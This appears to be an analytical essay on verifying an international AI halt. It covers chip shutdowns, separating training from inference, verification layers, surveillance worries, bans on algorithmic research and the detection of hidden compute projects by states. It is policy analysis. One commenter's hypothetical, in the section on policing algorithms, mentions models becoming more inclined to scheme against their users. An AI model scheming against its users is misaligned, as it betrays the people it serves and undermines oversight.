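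If the technical body decides that it can't tell whether chips are obeying the rules, the owner has to turn them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This rule allows the halt to be enforced before the technology for checking chip use is ready. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same fallback when they judge that inspectors could control known sites, because the operator of a consolidated site can cut power to all its chips from one point. Their judgment does not show that checks on what running chips are used for would work. Seven of the eight proposals they compared include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work.

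A shutdown would also end the services that a halt is supposed to preserve. People could keep using today's AI during a halt only if inspectors could reliably distinguish running a model from training one. The United States or China could also apparently block an order to turn off its own chips, because the model agreement lets each member of the Executive Council veto the technical body's decisions.

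### Telling training from running

To train a large model, thousands of chips constantly send each other updates to its weights. To run a finished model, a small group of chips can hold a complete copy and only needs to take in questions and send back text, which is far less data. Inspectors could therefore let chips exchange data freely within a small group but restrict the connections between groups. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. They believe this would need only minor changes to existing technology and would not require inspectors to read any code.

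The model agreement would probably require smaller groups. Under the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' timetable for finding clusters, 128 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three months. Slow connections would stop groups from combining their work, but inspectors would still need to know what each group was doing.

Inspectors could check for forbidden runs by accounting for a site's chip time. The operator lists every job its chips have done, inspectors confirm that the list is accurate, and both sides calculate how much chip time remains unexplained. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the site has kept the rules. Scher and Thiergart call this a non-trivial argument to make. On the same assumptions as before, a site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in just under three hours, or about 0.03% of a year, so inspectors would have to account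 for 99.97% of the site's work. Slow connections between groups of chips would make this less demanding, since unexplained hours scattered across groups are hard to combine into one large run.

Inspectors could check the list by re-running a random sample of the jobs. If a share *p* of the declared jobs is false and they re-run *n* jobs, the chance that they miss every false one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 1% of the jobs are false, re-running about 460 gives a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 0.03% are false, the same chance requires about 15,000, which is still very little for a site that handles millions of requests. This assumes that repeating an honest job gives the same answer. That is not always true of AI chips, so engineers would first have to make the results repeatable.

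Choosing whose machine repeats the job is harder. The machine needs the operator's model and data, so the operator fears theft, while the inspectors fear that the operator has rigged the machine. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this required a data centre that both sides trusted, which they called "a tall order". Later designs try to avoid that requirement. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published on MIRI's website, describes a design in which devices on the network cables record the traffic between chips. The operator commits to its records before anyone picks the sample, and the checks run on computers with no outside connection. The design could be used to check compliance with many kinds of rule, for example by showing whether chips are training or running a model and whether an operator uses only approved models.

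*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a recording device of this kind that needs no processor trusted by both sides. Passive splitters copy the light passing through a fibre-optic cable, and a "coin-flip" procedure lets the two sides generate a random number when they need one. The developers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

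How closely inspectors need to check what chips are used for depends on what a halt forbids. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the organisation's science advisers, says that states could check, now or soon, the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and running models. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that neither total FLOP nor this division would be enough to catch covert AI development. This is a serious problem for a slowdown such as Plan A, in which training continues and regulators have to know what kind of training it is. A halt is easier to check because its main rule is a limit on FLOP, but it has the same problem in the monitored range, where inspectors have to confirm that a developer is using only approved techniques.

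### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem into two goals. The first is to confirm that the uses of compute that states declare follow the rules. Inspectors check that the operator produced its models and outputs in the way it claims, and that these have the required properties, such as passing a safety test. The second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, either at known data centres or at hidden ones. Finding hidden sites needs its own methods, but the rest of the work happens at sites inspectors can visit.

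Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six largely independent methods for meeting these goals. They call these methods layers because inspectors could use several at once, so that one could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their own activity for confidential checking | Some features are already common, but both sides would need to trust the chips, and owners might have to replace insecure ones |
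| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips | Engineers still have to develop the taps and the methods of analysis |
| Sensors outside the chips | Inspectors compare power use and similar measurements with the declared work, and re-run some of it | Engineers still have to develop the sensors, the secure computers and the tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
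| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Ready, but success depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other's projects | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Verification would therefore have to rely on the three layers that depend on people. These need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.

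Baker and colleagues also designed their system for uses of thousands of chips over several months, whereas the MIRI model agreement covers any cluster of more than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues' plan to move small clusters into larger sites would partly solve this problem, since inspectors could then use the same equipment on all the clusters there. Any small clusters left in place would need other checks.

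### How long the technology would take

*AI 2040* is optimistic about verification technology. According to Astral Codex Ten, its supplement on verification describes equipment that would take one to two years to prepare and would let each side see what was happening in the other's data centres. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, recommends funding groups working on it.

Other estimates are longer or cover only part of the work. Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. The main exception was one version of the FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, records the contents of the chip's memory and can restrict which other chips it communicates with. They thought engineers could probably design and test this version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

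A year later, Scher and colleagues estimated that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could resist a capable state that was trying to cheat but feared being caught. They took the figure from a 2024 report by the researcher Onni Aarne and others, who thought less secure versions might be ready within months. Scher and colleagues did not subtract the year that had passed since that report because they had seen no significant progress. They thought that adding the finished features to chips that inspectors were already tracking might take another one or two years.

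The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions but similarly concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. That effort would include building and installing special-purpose equipment.

These estimates can all be right. A small team could perhaps demonstrate a network tap in months, while governments would need years to make one that a hostile intelligence agency couldn't defeat and to install it across the world's data centres. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unsolved engineering problems, including whether a split light signal would need amplifying, and asks whether manufacturers could make enough of the devices in time. He suggests starting with a system that checks only whether chips are running models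 rather than training them. A halt could use that simpler system for most of the chips it covers.

Work on verification is still at an early stage. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US &amp; China*, reports that it is building verification tools but needs companies and governments to say which claims are most important to check. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that government and industry form a consortium to "prototype and deploy" the technology.

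One to two years therefore seems plausible for a first working system, if somebody pays for it and both governments accept a simple design. That estimate seems less plausible for a system that could withstand a determined state. Even one to two years is too long for the schedule in *AI 2040*, which allows only about six months after the deal to set up verification. Engineers would have to start six to eighteen months before either government had agreed to use their work.

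If a halt were signed tomorrow, its inspectors could count chips, monitor entrances, interview staff and slow the connections between machines. Where those measures were not enough, the agreement would require owners to keep their chips turned off, possibly for years.

### The surveillance objection

Equipment that shows inspectors whether chips are training a model might also let them read what people ask AI systems. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of Plan A argues that taps on the optical cables would give governments physical access to almost all AI traffic in readable form. By the scenario's 2030s, people would be using AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read this traffic could learn much of what happens in society.

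*AI 2040* offers some protection through zero data retention, meaning that AI companies would not store what users type. The critic thinks it covers far too little. The plan would allow at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to run consumer AI with full zero retention, and 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic form. Up to 100 billion could run with no such protection. If operators reached all three caps, full protection would cover about one-millionth of the world's AI computing.

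The critic also points out that Plan A has an elaborate system to stop either power from leaving the deal, but nothing to stop a government from dropping the privacy rules and keeping everything else. People could not protect their privacy by running new models on their own machines, because the plan bans new open-weight models, which anyone can download.

One of the scenario's authors replied that surveillance would be even worse under Plans B, C and D. Plan A would have more leading AI companies in more countries, and the public could see how they trained and regulated their models. On surveillance, the author wrote, "Only Plan S can seriously claim to be less scary." They also thought that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with far more zero retention. But they accepted that the two governments could begin with Plan A and then move to a more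 authoritarian version. The author thereby conceded the critic's main point, but added that it also counts against the other plans.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, defends Plan A by comparing it with the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies have to be secure, but he says nobody thinks this has produced a police state. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules requiring chipmakers to identify their customers and check their physical security, and hardly anybody noticed.

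Alexander argues that AI companies already monitor conversations. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. The company then banned the user's account, but its leaders decided not to tell the police.

His comparison with medicines works well for the registration of chips but does much less to answer the worry about taps, because an inspector at a Xanax factory learns about pills, not what patients tell their doctors. The medicine rules also include a database of individual customers, which any doctor in the state can consult. One commenter under the critic's post pointed out that the American government can already make a company hand over recorded conversations if it has good reason to suspect a crime, but Plan A would give it direct access to the hardware.

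Alexander acknowledges that the end of new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom, though he doubts that companies would still be giving away models that cost billions to train. He also concedes, largely in agreement with the critic, that a less idealistic government could pass the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out those that spread it.

### Does the objection apply to a halt?

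A halt would give inspectors less reason to read AI traffic than Plan A, under which AI keeps improving until most economic activity depends on it. Under a halt, people would keep using roughly the models they have now, and inspectors would mainly need to know that nobody was training better ones. If they could establish this by limiting the connections between chips, they wouldn't need to read any conversations.

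People could also keep more of their AI use private. The model agreement allows anyone to run existing open-weight models on up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Alexander says that Plan A wouldn't track down existing open-weight models either, but they would soon fall far behind the monitored ones. During a halt, the gap would stay about as large as it was at the start. The author's concession about Plan S is therefore reasonable, although the reply does not explain it.

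Other checks would raise the privacy problem again, because repeating a sample of a chatbot's work requires feeding the original questions into a machine. The system design published on MIRI's website would keep those checks in isolated rooms. It also allows for later use of zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method that lets inspectors confirm a claim without seeing the data behind it. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

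The greatest risk to privacy comes from what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but that is less reassuring the later a halt begins. If the models available when it began could do useful AI research, inspectors would have to know what users were asking them to do, and the critic's objection would apply to a halt almost as strongly as to Plan A. It might also apply for longer, since a halt could last for decades.

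Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralised chips and monitoring, but argue that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and international oversight as safeguards. The agreement's article on chip use provides for less intrusive inspection of sites that matter to national security, but the protection of ordinary users' data appears only in a footnote, which recommends that the checks be secure and narrow "when possible".

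## Banning research on better algorithms

A halt enforced only by counting chips and checking their use would weaken every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to restrict such research too, though they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea".

### How fast a cap on compute weakens

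Their figure of a threefold gain each year comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others, which estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. Over ten years, that range makes a very large difference. The table assumes that the FLOP limit stays at 10<sup>24</sup> and that 16 H100s need two years for such a run today.

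| Compute needed halves every | Gain per year | What a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run would match after ten years | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today | 2 days |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP today | Half an hour |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP today | 4 seconds |

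The bottom row is absurd as a forecast, and even the middle one holds only if a trend from years when experiments were growing continues after governments cap the chips. But even at the slowest rate, an unmonitored cluster could do in a weekend what the agreement now bans.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry about a similar jump in fine-tuning, which could make existing models more dangerous without any large training run. Officials could tell from steady progress that the limits were failing, but a jump might give them no warning. The If Anyone Builds It treaty's drafters think large gains remain, since people learn from much less data than AI models do.

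### What the drafts would ban

The model agreement restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would "significantly" raise its abilities or "dramatically" cut the compute it needs. It also restricts research on training a model across scattered sites and on evading the FLOP limits. The restrictions extend to better AI chips and better ways to make them. Chips matter because more efficient ones use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

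The book's treaty has a broader list, which includes any improvement in capability or efficiency, however small, and research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. A student who made training 2% cheaper would be doing restricted research under that treaty but probably not under the model agreement.

The broader list still has a gap. The book's ban is meant to cover advances in how people run finished models, but its definition leaves out methods that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. Software that gets better results from an existing model by running it for longer could escape the ban.

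Under both drafts, a Research Controls division with a representative from each member state decides which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. States may not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. The book's treaty also requires every state to have a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work is close to what is banned, punishes violations and gives people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. As a precedent for severe penalties, its drafters point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for sharing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent.

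International officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they live and work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters think this may be feasible because the research depends on so few people. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical, although about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. States could also offer whistleblowers money and asylum.

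### Experiments too small to see

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on research into better algorithms, but leaves open which research the ban should cover. The list includes staff monitoring, reviews of research plans and papers, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against secret projects. As an example of rewards for whistleblowers, he cites an American financial regulator's programme that gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

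The ban would be hard to enforce mainly because the experiments can be small. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s, or about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. That is half the hardware that the drafts let anyone own without monitoring and a tenth of the FLOP that would require approval. Somebody could therefore break the research ban while obeying every rule about chips, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

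But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important help much more at large scale. Researchers would eventually need a bigger cluster to learn which ideas worked. If they used a declared one, inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods. Scher considers this check especially valuable because it would stop a secret group from using the world's largest data centres to exploit its discoveries. It would not help against a group with a large enough cluster of its own.

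Making the research illegal would also deter most people, whether or not inspectors could catch them. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress also fell to 10% of its previous rate, the ten-year gain in the middle row of the table would shrink from about 33,000 times to less than three times. This is the best argument for a research ban, since it suggests that even an imperfect ban could keep a compute cap useful for a decade. But it depends on progress falling in proportion to effort, and a few talented people who ignored the law might contribute far more than their share.

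The argument also weakens if AI systems do the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. People could copy such systems easily, and smaller ones could run on consumer hardware. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, leaving inspectors with fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors would have one advantage, because monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

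### Plan S and Plan A

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes the shutdown in Plan S as a ban on "compute-intensive AI R&D". Governments would enforce it with declarations of compute and physical inspections, and wouldn't need to see each other's algorithms. The supplement's comparison of policies assumes that nobody discovers new algorithms under Plan S. If Barnett's figures are right, a ban on large experiments wouldn't guarantee that, because half of the ideas he studied needed only small experiments.

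Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to secrecy. Companies would publish almost all their algorithms, code and documentation, but not their model weights. Anyone could buy time in the research data centres and run experiments on the latest models. The two governments would decide which algorithms companies could use and how fast capabilities could grow. Most progress would come from adding chips, which are easier to count.

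The supplement's main reason for this openness is that governments and companies would make better decisions if outside experts could look for mistakes in safety cases. Its second reason is that companies and governments would find it much harder to abuse their power. Companies would also have less reason to look for new algorithms if competitors could copy them at once. The supplement argues that secrecy would be very hard to maintain anyway, since a researcher can memorise an algorithm and walk out with it. It very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects under full openness, 47% if auditors filtered what left the data centres, and 14% if researchers could not leave at all.

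Publication alone would not slow research enough. According to a podcaster who commented on the scenario, one of its authors conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* acknowledges that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to organise as a market in permits than some of the plan's other rules. Companies might also not accept openness. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes this as difficult to achieve because companies would lose valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

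### The dispute over publication and policing

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post announcing *AI 2040* argued that limits on data centres would not save humanity if researchers could still talk freely, because somebody would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, security clearances for researchers, and Chinese officials in American laboratories and vice versa. He pointed out that Google had openly published the transformer, and that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it.

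One of the scenario's authors replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. The author also objected to restricting speech in general, but was open to a stricter plan if governments had the will and could reduce the harm. The concern about public judgment is stronger under Plan A, where the public has to judge a stream of new models, than during a halt. But even during a halt, people would need to know enough about AI to decide when to end it, and alignment researchers would need to publish work that might also make AI more capable.

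Another participant asked what would happen if inspectors from both countries saw a very efficient algorithm that nobody else knew about, since each government could then run it in secret. The commenter replied that keeping it from everyone else would still be better, but he put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even then. His proposal would mostly gain time, and only until somebody discovered such an algorithm.

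Another participant doubted that regulators could police algorithms at all, and told a story to explain why. An Indian company publishes a paper on training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. The responsible American agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about a computing cluster harming fish in the ocean. By the time its talks with India make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. Later tests give hints that the models may have become more inclined to scheme against their users, but the president is busy with a war and a conference about the fish.

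The participant concluded that regulators could at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress, and that governments would be much better at controlling chips, factories and chip-making machines. If he is right, compute needs would halve every 16 months instead of every eight, and a fixed cap would still become about 180 times weaker in ten years. He would dismantle the chip supply chain, which he thinks would take 10–20 years to rebuild. Another participant would keep chips scarce and let algorithms improve slowly, and guessed that this could often gain 15–30 years.

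The story is aimed at Plan A, whose regulators have to judge new techniques one by one. A ban would remove the need for many of those judgments, but the Indian case would still be hard to decide under MIRI's agreement. The company would say that it had only made its product more pleasant, and the Research Controls division would have to decide whether the data "significantly" improved general abilities. Scher admits that improvements in data are hard to define and detect.

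### Precedents for restricting research

The main precedent cited for such a ban is the Atomic Energy Act, which made information about designing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. It is unclear whether this violates the First Amendment. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Under a 1951 law, the United States also imposed secrecy orders on patent applications, including hundreds related to cryptography.

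When nuclear secrecy began, governments largely controlled the relevant knowledge, and a bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium. By contrast, the book acknowledges that AI know-how is already spread across private companies, and the hardware for small experiments is commercially available.

Cryptography is a closer match because it consists of mathematics and software that private researchers can develop cheaply. The book cites the American arms-export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996. But one commenter under the *AI 2040* post calls the 1990s attempt to control its export a complete failure and concludes that governments should control hardware and leave ideas open. The book does not explain why AI algorithms would be easier to contain.

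These American laws also had a different purpose. They withheld knowledge from rivals while the government kept using it, whereas a halt would have to stop the government's own researchers too. The drafters' closest example of banning a weapon in advance is the protocol on blinding lasers, which they note bans using and transferring the weapons but not testing them.

The most encouraging precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to fund peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists. A halt would also leave many specialists without their old jobs, and supporting the few hundred most important ones would cost little compared with policing them. But someone who believes superintelligence would be good for the world might not take the money.

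### Where the drafts stop

MIRI's drafts are fairly clear about who would enforce the ban, and Scher considers opponents ranging from secret state projects to rogue academics. The drafts are much vaguer about which research the ban covers. Developers can check their work against the FLOP limits, but officials would have to decide what counts as "significantly" or "dramatically". The drafts could have proposed a test, such as how much a method reduces the compute needed to reach a given score, although a researcher might have to run the banned experiment to find out.

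They also don't describe what would happen after a breakthrough became public. The book's treaty would let the director-general tighten the limits at once. If a new method cut compute needs as much as the transformer did, keeping the same margin of safety would mean lowering the cap from 16 H100-equivalents to about two. Inspectors would have to look for clusters of three chips, and the drafters already expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

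## Hidden projects: how they would be found and how far they could get

Limits on chips and research don't stop a project that inspectors don't know about. A halt could still survive some hidden chips, but only if governments could find every large site and the sites too small to find had too little computing power to build anything dangerous while the halt lasted.

The texts differ widely on how much computing power a hidden project would need to be dangerous. MIRI's draft calls for inspectors to monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. *AI 2040* describes a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents and predicts that it would fail.

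### Finding a large site

Electricity use is one of the better clues to a hidden project. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, nearly twice what the chips draw alone, because the rest of each server also uses power. They cite a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 7,700 H100s. Inspectors could visit that many sites and monitor power grids and private generators for unexplained demand.

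This clue gets weaker as chips improve. The 500,000 H100-equivalents in *AI 2040*'s hidden project would need about 650 megawatts if they were all H100s. That is more than twice what xAI's Colossus, then the leading AI supercomputer, needed in March 2025. But AI supercomputers have been doing about a third more work per watt each year, and after six years at that rate the same computing power would need only about 110 megawatts. The model agreement's ban on research into better chips is partly meant to slow this improvement.

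Satellites can show whether a company is building what it says it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites, Colossus in Memphis and a data centre that Khazna is building at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. At both, the images did not match what companies had announced, and the study concludes that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits and company publications alone. Such evidence would be useful to an inspector checking a state's declarations. But finding a hidden site would be harder, because the owners had announced both of these sites and the researchers knew where to look.

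Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, combines satellite images with building permits and includes a report on a Huawei site at Horinger in China. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so analysts have many months to notice one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, including the number and width of its fans. The true cooling capacity can be double or half the estimate. Epoch AI starts its search from news, rumours and existing databases, and acknowledges that it will miss some obscure sites, as well as many below 100 megawatts that could add up to a lot of compute. A 100-megawatt site could run about 77,000 H100s. With chips from the end of the decade, the same power might run nearly as much compute as the hidden project has in *AI 2040*.

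Governments have better satellites than Epoch AI and can order utilities to hand over records. Even so, Baker and colleagues list satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to their six layers of verification. The IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize" ways to monitor other countries' AI compute without those countries' help, which suggests the agencies are not yet ready to do it.

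Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could use customer records to trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not match to a company. That would leave around a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weak because smugglers have already emptied warehouses whose owners looked legitimate on paper, and a state could also use chips that its own companies had bought openly. Even if the bound holds, it does not rule out a hidden project like the one in *AI 2040*, which has half a million chips.

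Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out with full confidence that someone could do it. They are less sure that 10,000 would be difficult to hide. They say the smallest site governments could find depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining every method, which outsiders can hardly estimate from public information.

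Spies, defectors and whistleblowers could also expose a hidden project. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence as highly feasible within a year, while Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear. The two judgments are compatible, since an agency can start recruiting informants without knowing whether any of them will learn about the project. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors don't always need to see the violation itself. Under the nuclear non-proliferation rules, a state that refuses to cooperate with inspectors can be presumed to be hiding something, and an AI agreement could adopt the same presumption. This would help when inspectors suspected a particular building, but not when they didn't know where to look.

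### The covert project in AI 2040

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that hidden projects were one of the main concerns behind Plan A from the start. His team assumed that the United States and China do not trust each other at all, and asked what a state could get away with. In a side branch of the story, the Chinese government secretly builds an AI project with smuggled chips. The team estimated how many chips the project could obtain, how much power it would need and how fast it would progress.

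One author told a reader that the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The hidden project therefore has 0.25% of the world's compute, and the open projects have about 200 times as much for research.

In the scenario, governments are expected to miss 1.5% of chips, which would be 3 million H100-equivalents. The hidden project would need a sixth of them. It could not easily collect them all, because Kokotajlo expects much of the compute outside large data centres to be in laptops and small companies' servers.

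A supplement to the scenario estimates how much compute China could divert if it began a year before the deal and did the job well. It gives an 80% chance that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, assuming the American government carries out the plan competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as the project in the story has. A reader quotes the estimate under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors.

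| Hidden compute | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Open research compute per unit of hidden compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the supplement's range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| Project in the story | 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 |
| Supplement's median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 |
| High end of the supplement's range | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 36 |
| All chips that governments fail to find | 3 million | 1.5% | 33 |

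Reaching the high end of the range would require nearly every unfound chip in the world. The story's project is well below the median, so it is a fairly easy test of Plan A. According to the post, the median does not yet account for the chance that somebody discovers the project later. The story's project uses less compute than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

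A hidden project wins only if it stays secret and progresses fast enough. The scenario puts the chance of both at less than 10% "in this particular scenario" and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. One reader calculated that the branch implies the hidden project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, four years after the open projects. So on the central estimate, the hidden project would lose the race even if nobody found it.

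The long delay also gives inspectors more time. If they had the same chance of finding the project every year, its chance of staying hidden would fall as follows.

| Chance of discovery each year | Survives 3 years | Survives 14 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 49% | 21% |
| 10% | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 15% | 61% | 10% | 1% |

A chance of detection of about 15% a year would cut the odds of staying hidden until 2044 to 10%, even if speed were no obstacle. The real chance probably varies, because the project is most exposed while it is diverting chips and building, and a site that has survived its first few years may be well hidden. The authors expect better tools, such as reliable lie detectors, to make them very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists. One of them thought governments would very likely detect a project of this size even without such tools, but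 was less sure.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain from a hidden project even if it failed, because signing the deal would slow the United States, which could be a goal in itself. The commenter therefore thought cheating much more likely than 10%. The 10% is the chance that a hidden project succeeds, not the chance that China starts one, but the objection still weakens the claim that cheating would not be worthwhile. A government might also want a hidden project as insurance in case the other side was cheating. And Scher and colleagues, who would halt AI development over a 10% chance of extinction, could hardly accept a rule that gave a cheat nearly a 10% chance of success.

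### What the estimate depends on

The result depends most on the assumption that AI progress is limited by compute. The reader who worked out the 2044 date asked why the hidden project should take more than ten years to do what the leading companies were about to do in one. The author answered that the project had far less compute.

The model is less extreme than that makes it sound, because it already gives compute much less weight than one might expect. If progress were proportional to compute, a project with 1/200 of the compute would take 200 years to do a year's work. The branch implies about 14 years, partly because ideas leak from the open projects. If compute mattered even less, so that the hidden project was only three times slower than the open ones, it would finish in about 2033. With a 10% chance of discovery each year, it would have almost a three-in-four chance of staying hidden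 until then.

The evidence on this point is mixed. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied needed only small experiments. Both figures could be right, because a few innovations that need large experiments might account for most of the progress. Another participant quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks that researchers working with small models will find the way to human-level AI, and that once they have, tens of thousands of groups could probably train a superintelligence from scratch.

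A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* raised the same worry by comparing chips with the human brain. If a brain needs about one petaFLOP (a thousand trillion operations) per second, as the reader assumed, one H100 could in principle run one brain's worth of thinking, and the median hidden project could run 1.5 million. The author replied that algorithms spread to hidden projects but chips do not, which is why Plan A holds back algorithms and lets compute grow. This is a good reason to keep new algorithms from appearing, but it doesn't help if the hidden project discovers one itself.

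The post says that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that more work could improve the analysis considerably. In the comments, an author added that hidden projects become much more worrying if the deal comes late, when AI systems can already do much of AI research. The scenario's deal comes about a year before AI can take over the coding, and the author thought things looked very good on that timing. But Kokotajlo's own median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If he is right, a deal signed in 2029 would come too late for that favourable assessment to apply.

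Kokotajlo concludes from the model that anyone who thinks a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's compute should also think the leading companies could do so in a few months. On that view, hidden projects are hard to police, but the race already under way is even more frightening. If progress instead needs vast amounts of compute, the race is slower and hidden projects are weak.

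The conditional seems right, but it is awkward for people who want a halt. Kokotajlo associates the fast version with Yudkowsky, who has long thought that an AI might improve itself to superintelligence within a month. The people most convinced that a halt is needed therefore tend to hold the beliefs under which hidden chips are most dangerous. This is probably why MIRI's limit is 16 chips while *AI 2040* can tolerate 500,000.

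### Whether hidden chips matter more in a halt

Because a halt stops the open projects, Kokotajlo thinks people should worry that a large hidden one will eventually "build something crazy". He also told 80,000 Hours that the compute left over after a deal would be too little to matter much within a couple of years but enough to do "all sorts of things" over decades, which is how long halts are supposed to last.

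Kokotajlo says that a hidden project would probably steal much of its progress from the open projects. If a halt's research ban worked, there would be little left to steal, so the hidden project would progress more slowly than in Plan A. But it would not have to beat anybody. The premise of a halt is that any superintelligence would be a disaster, so the project would only have to finish before somebody found it.

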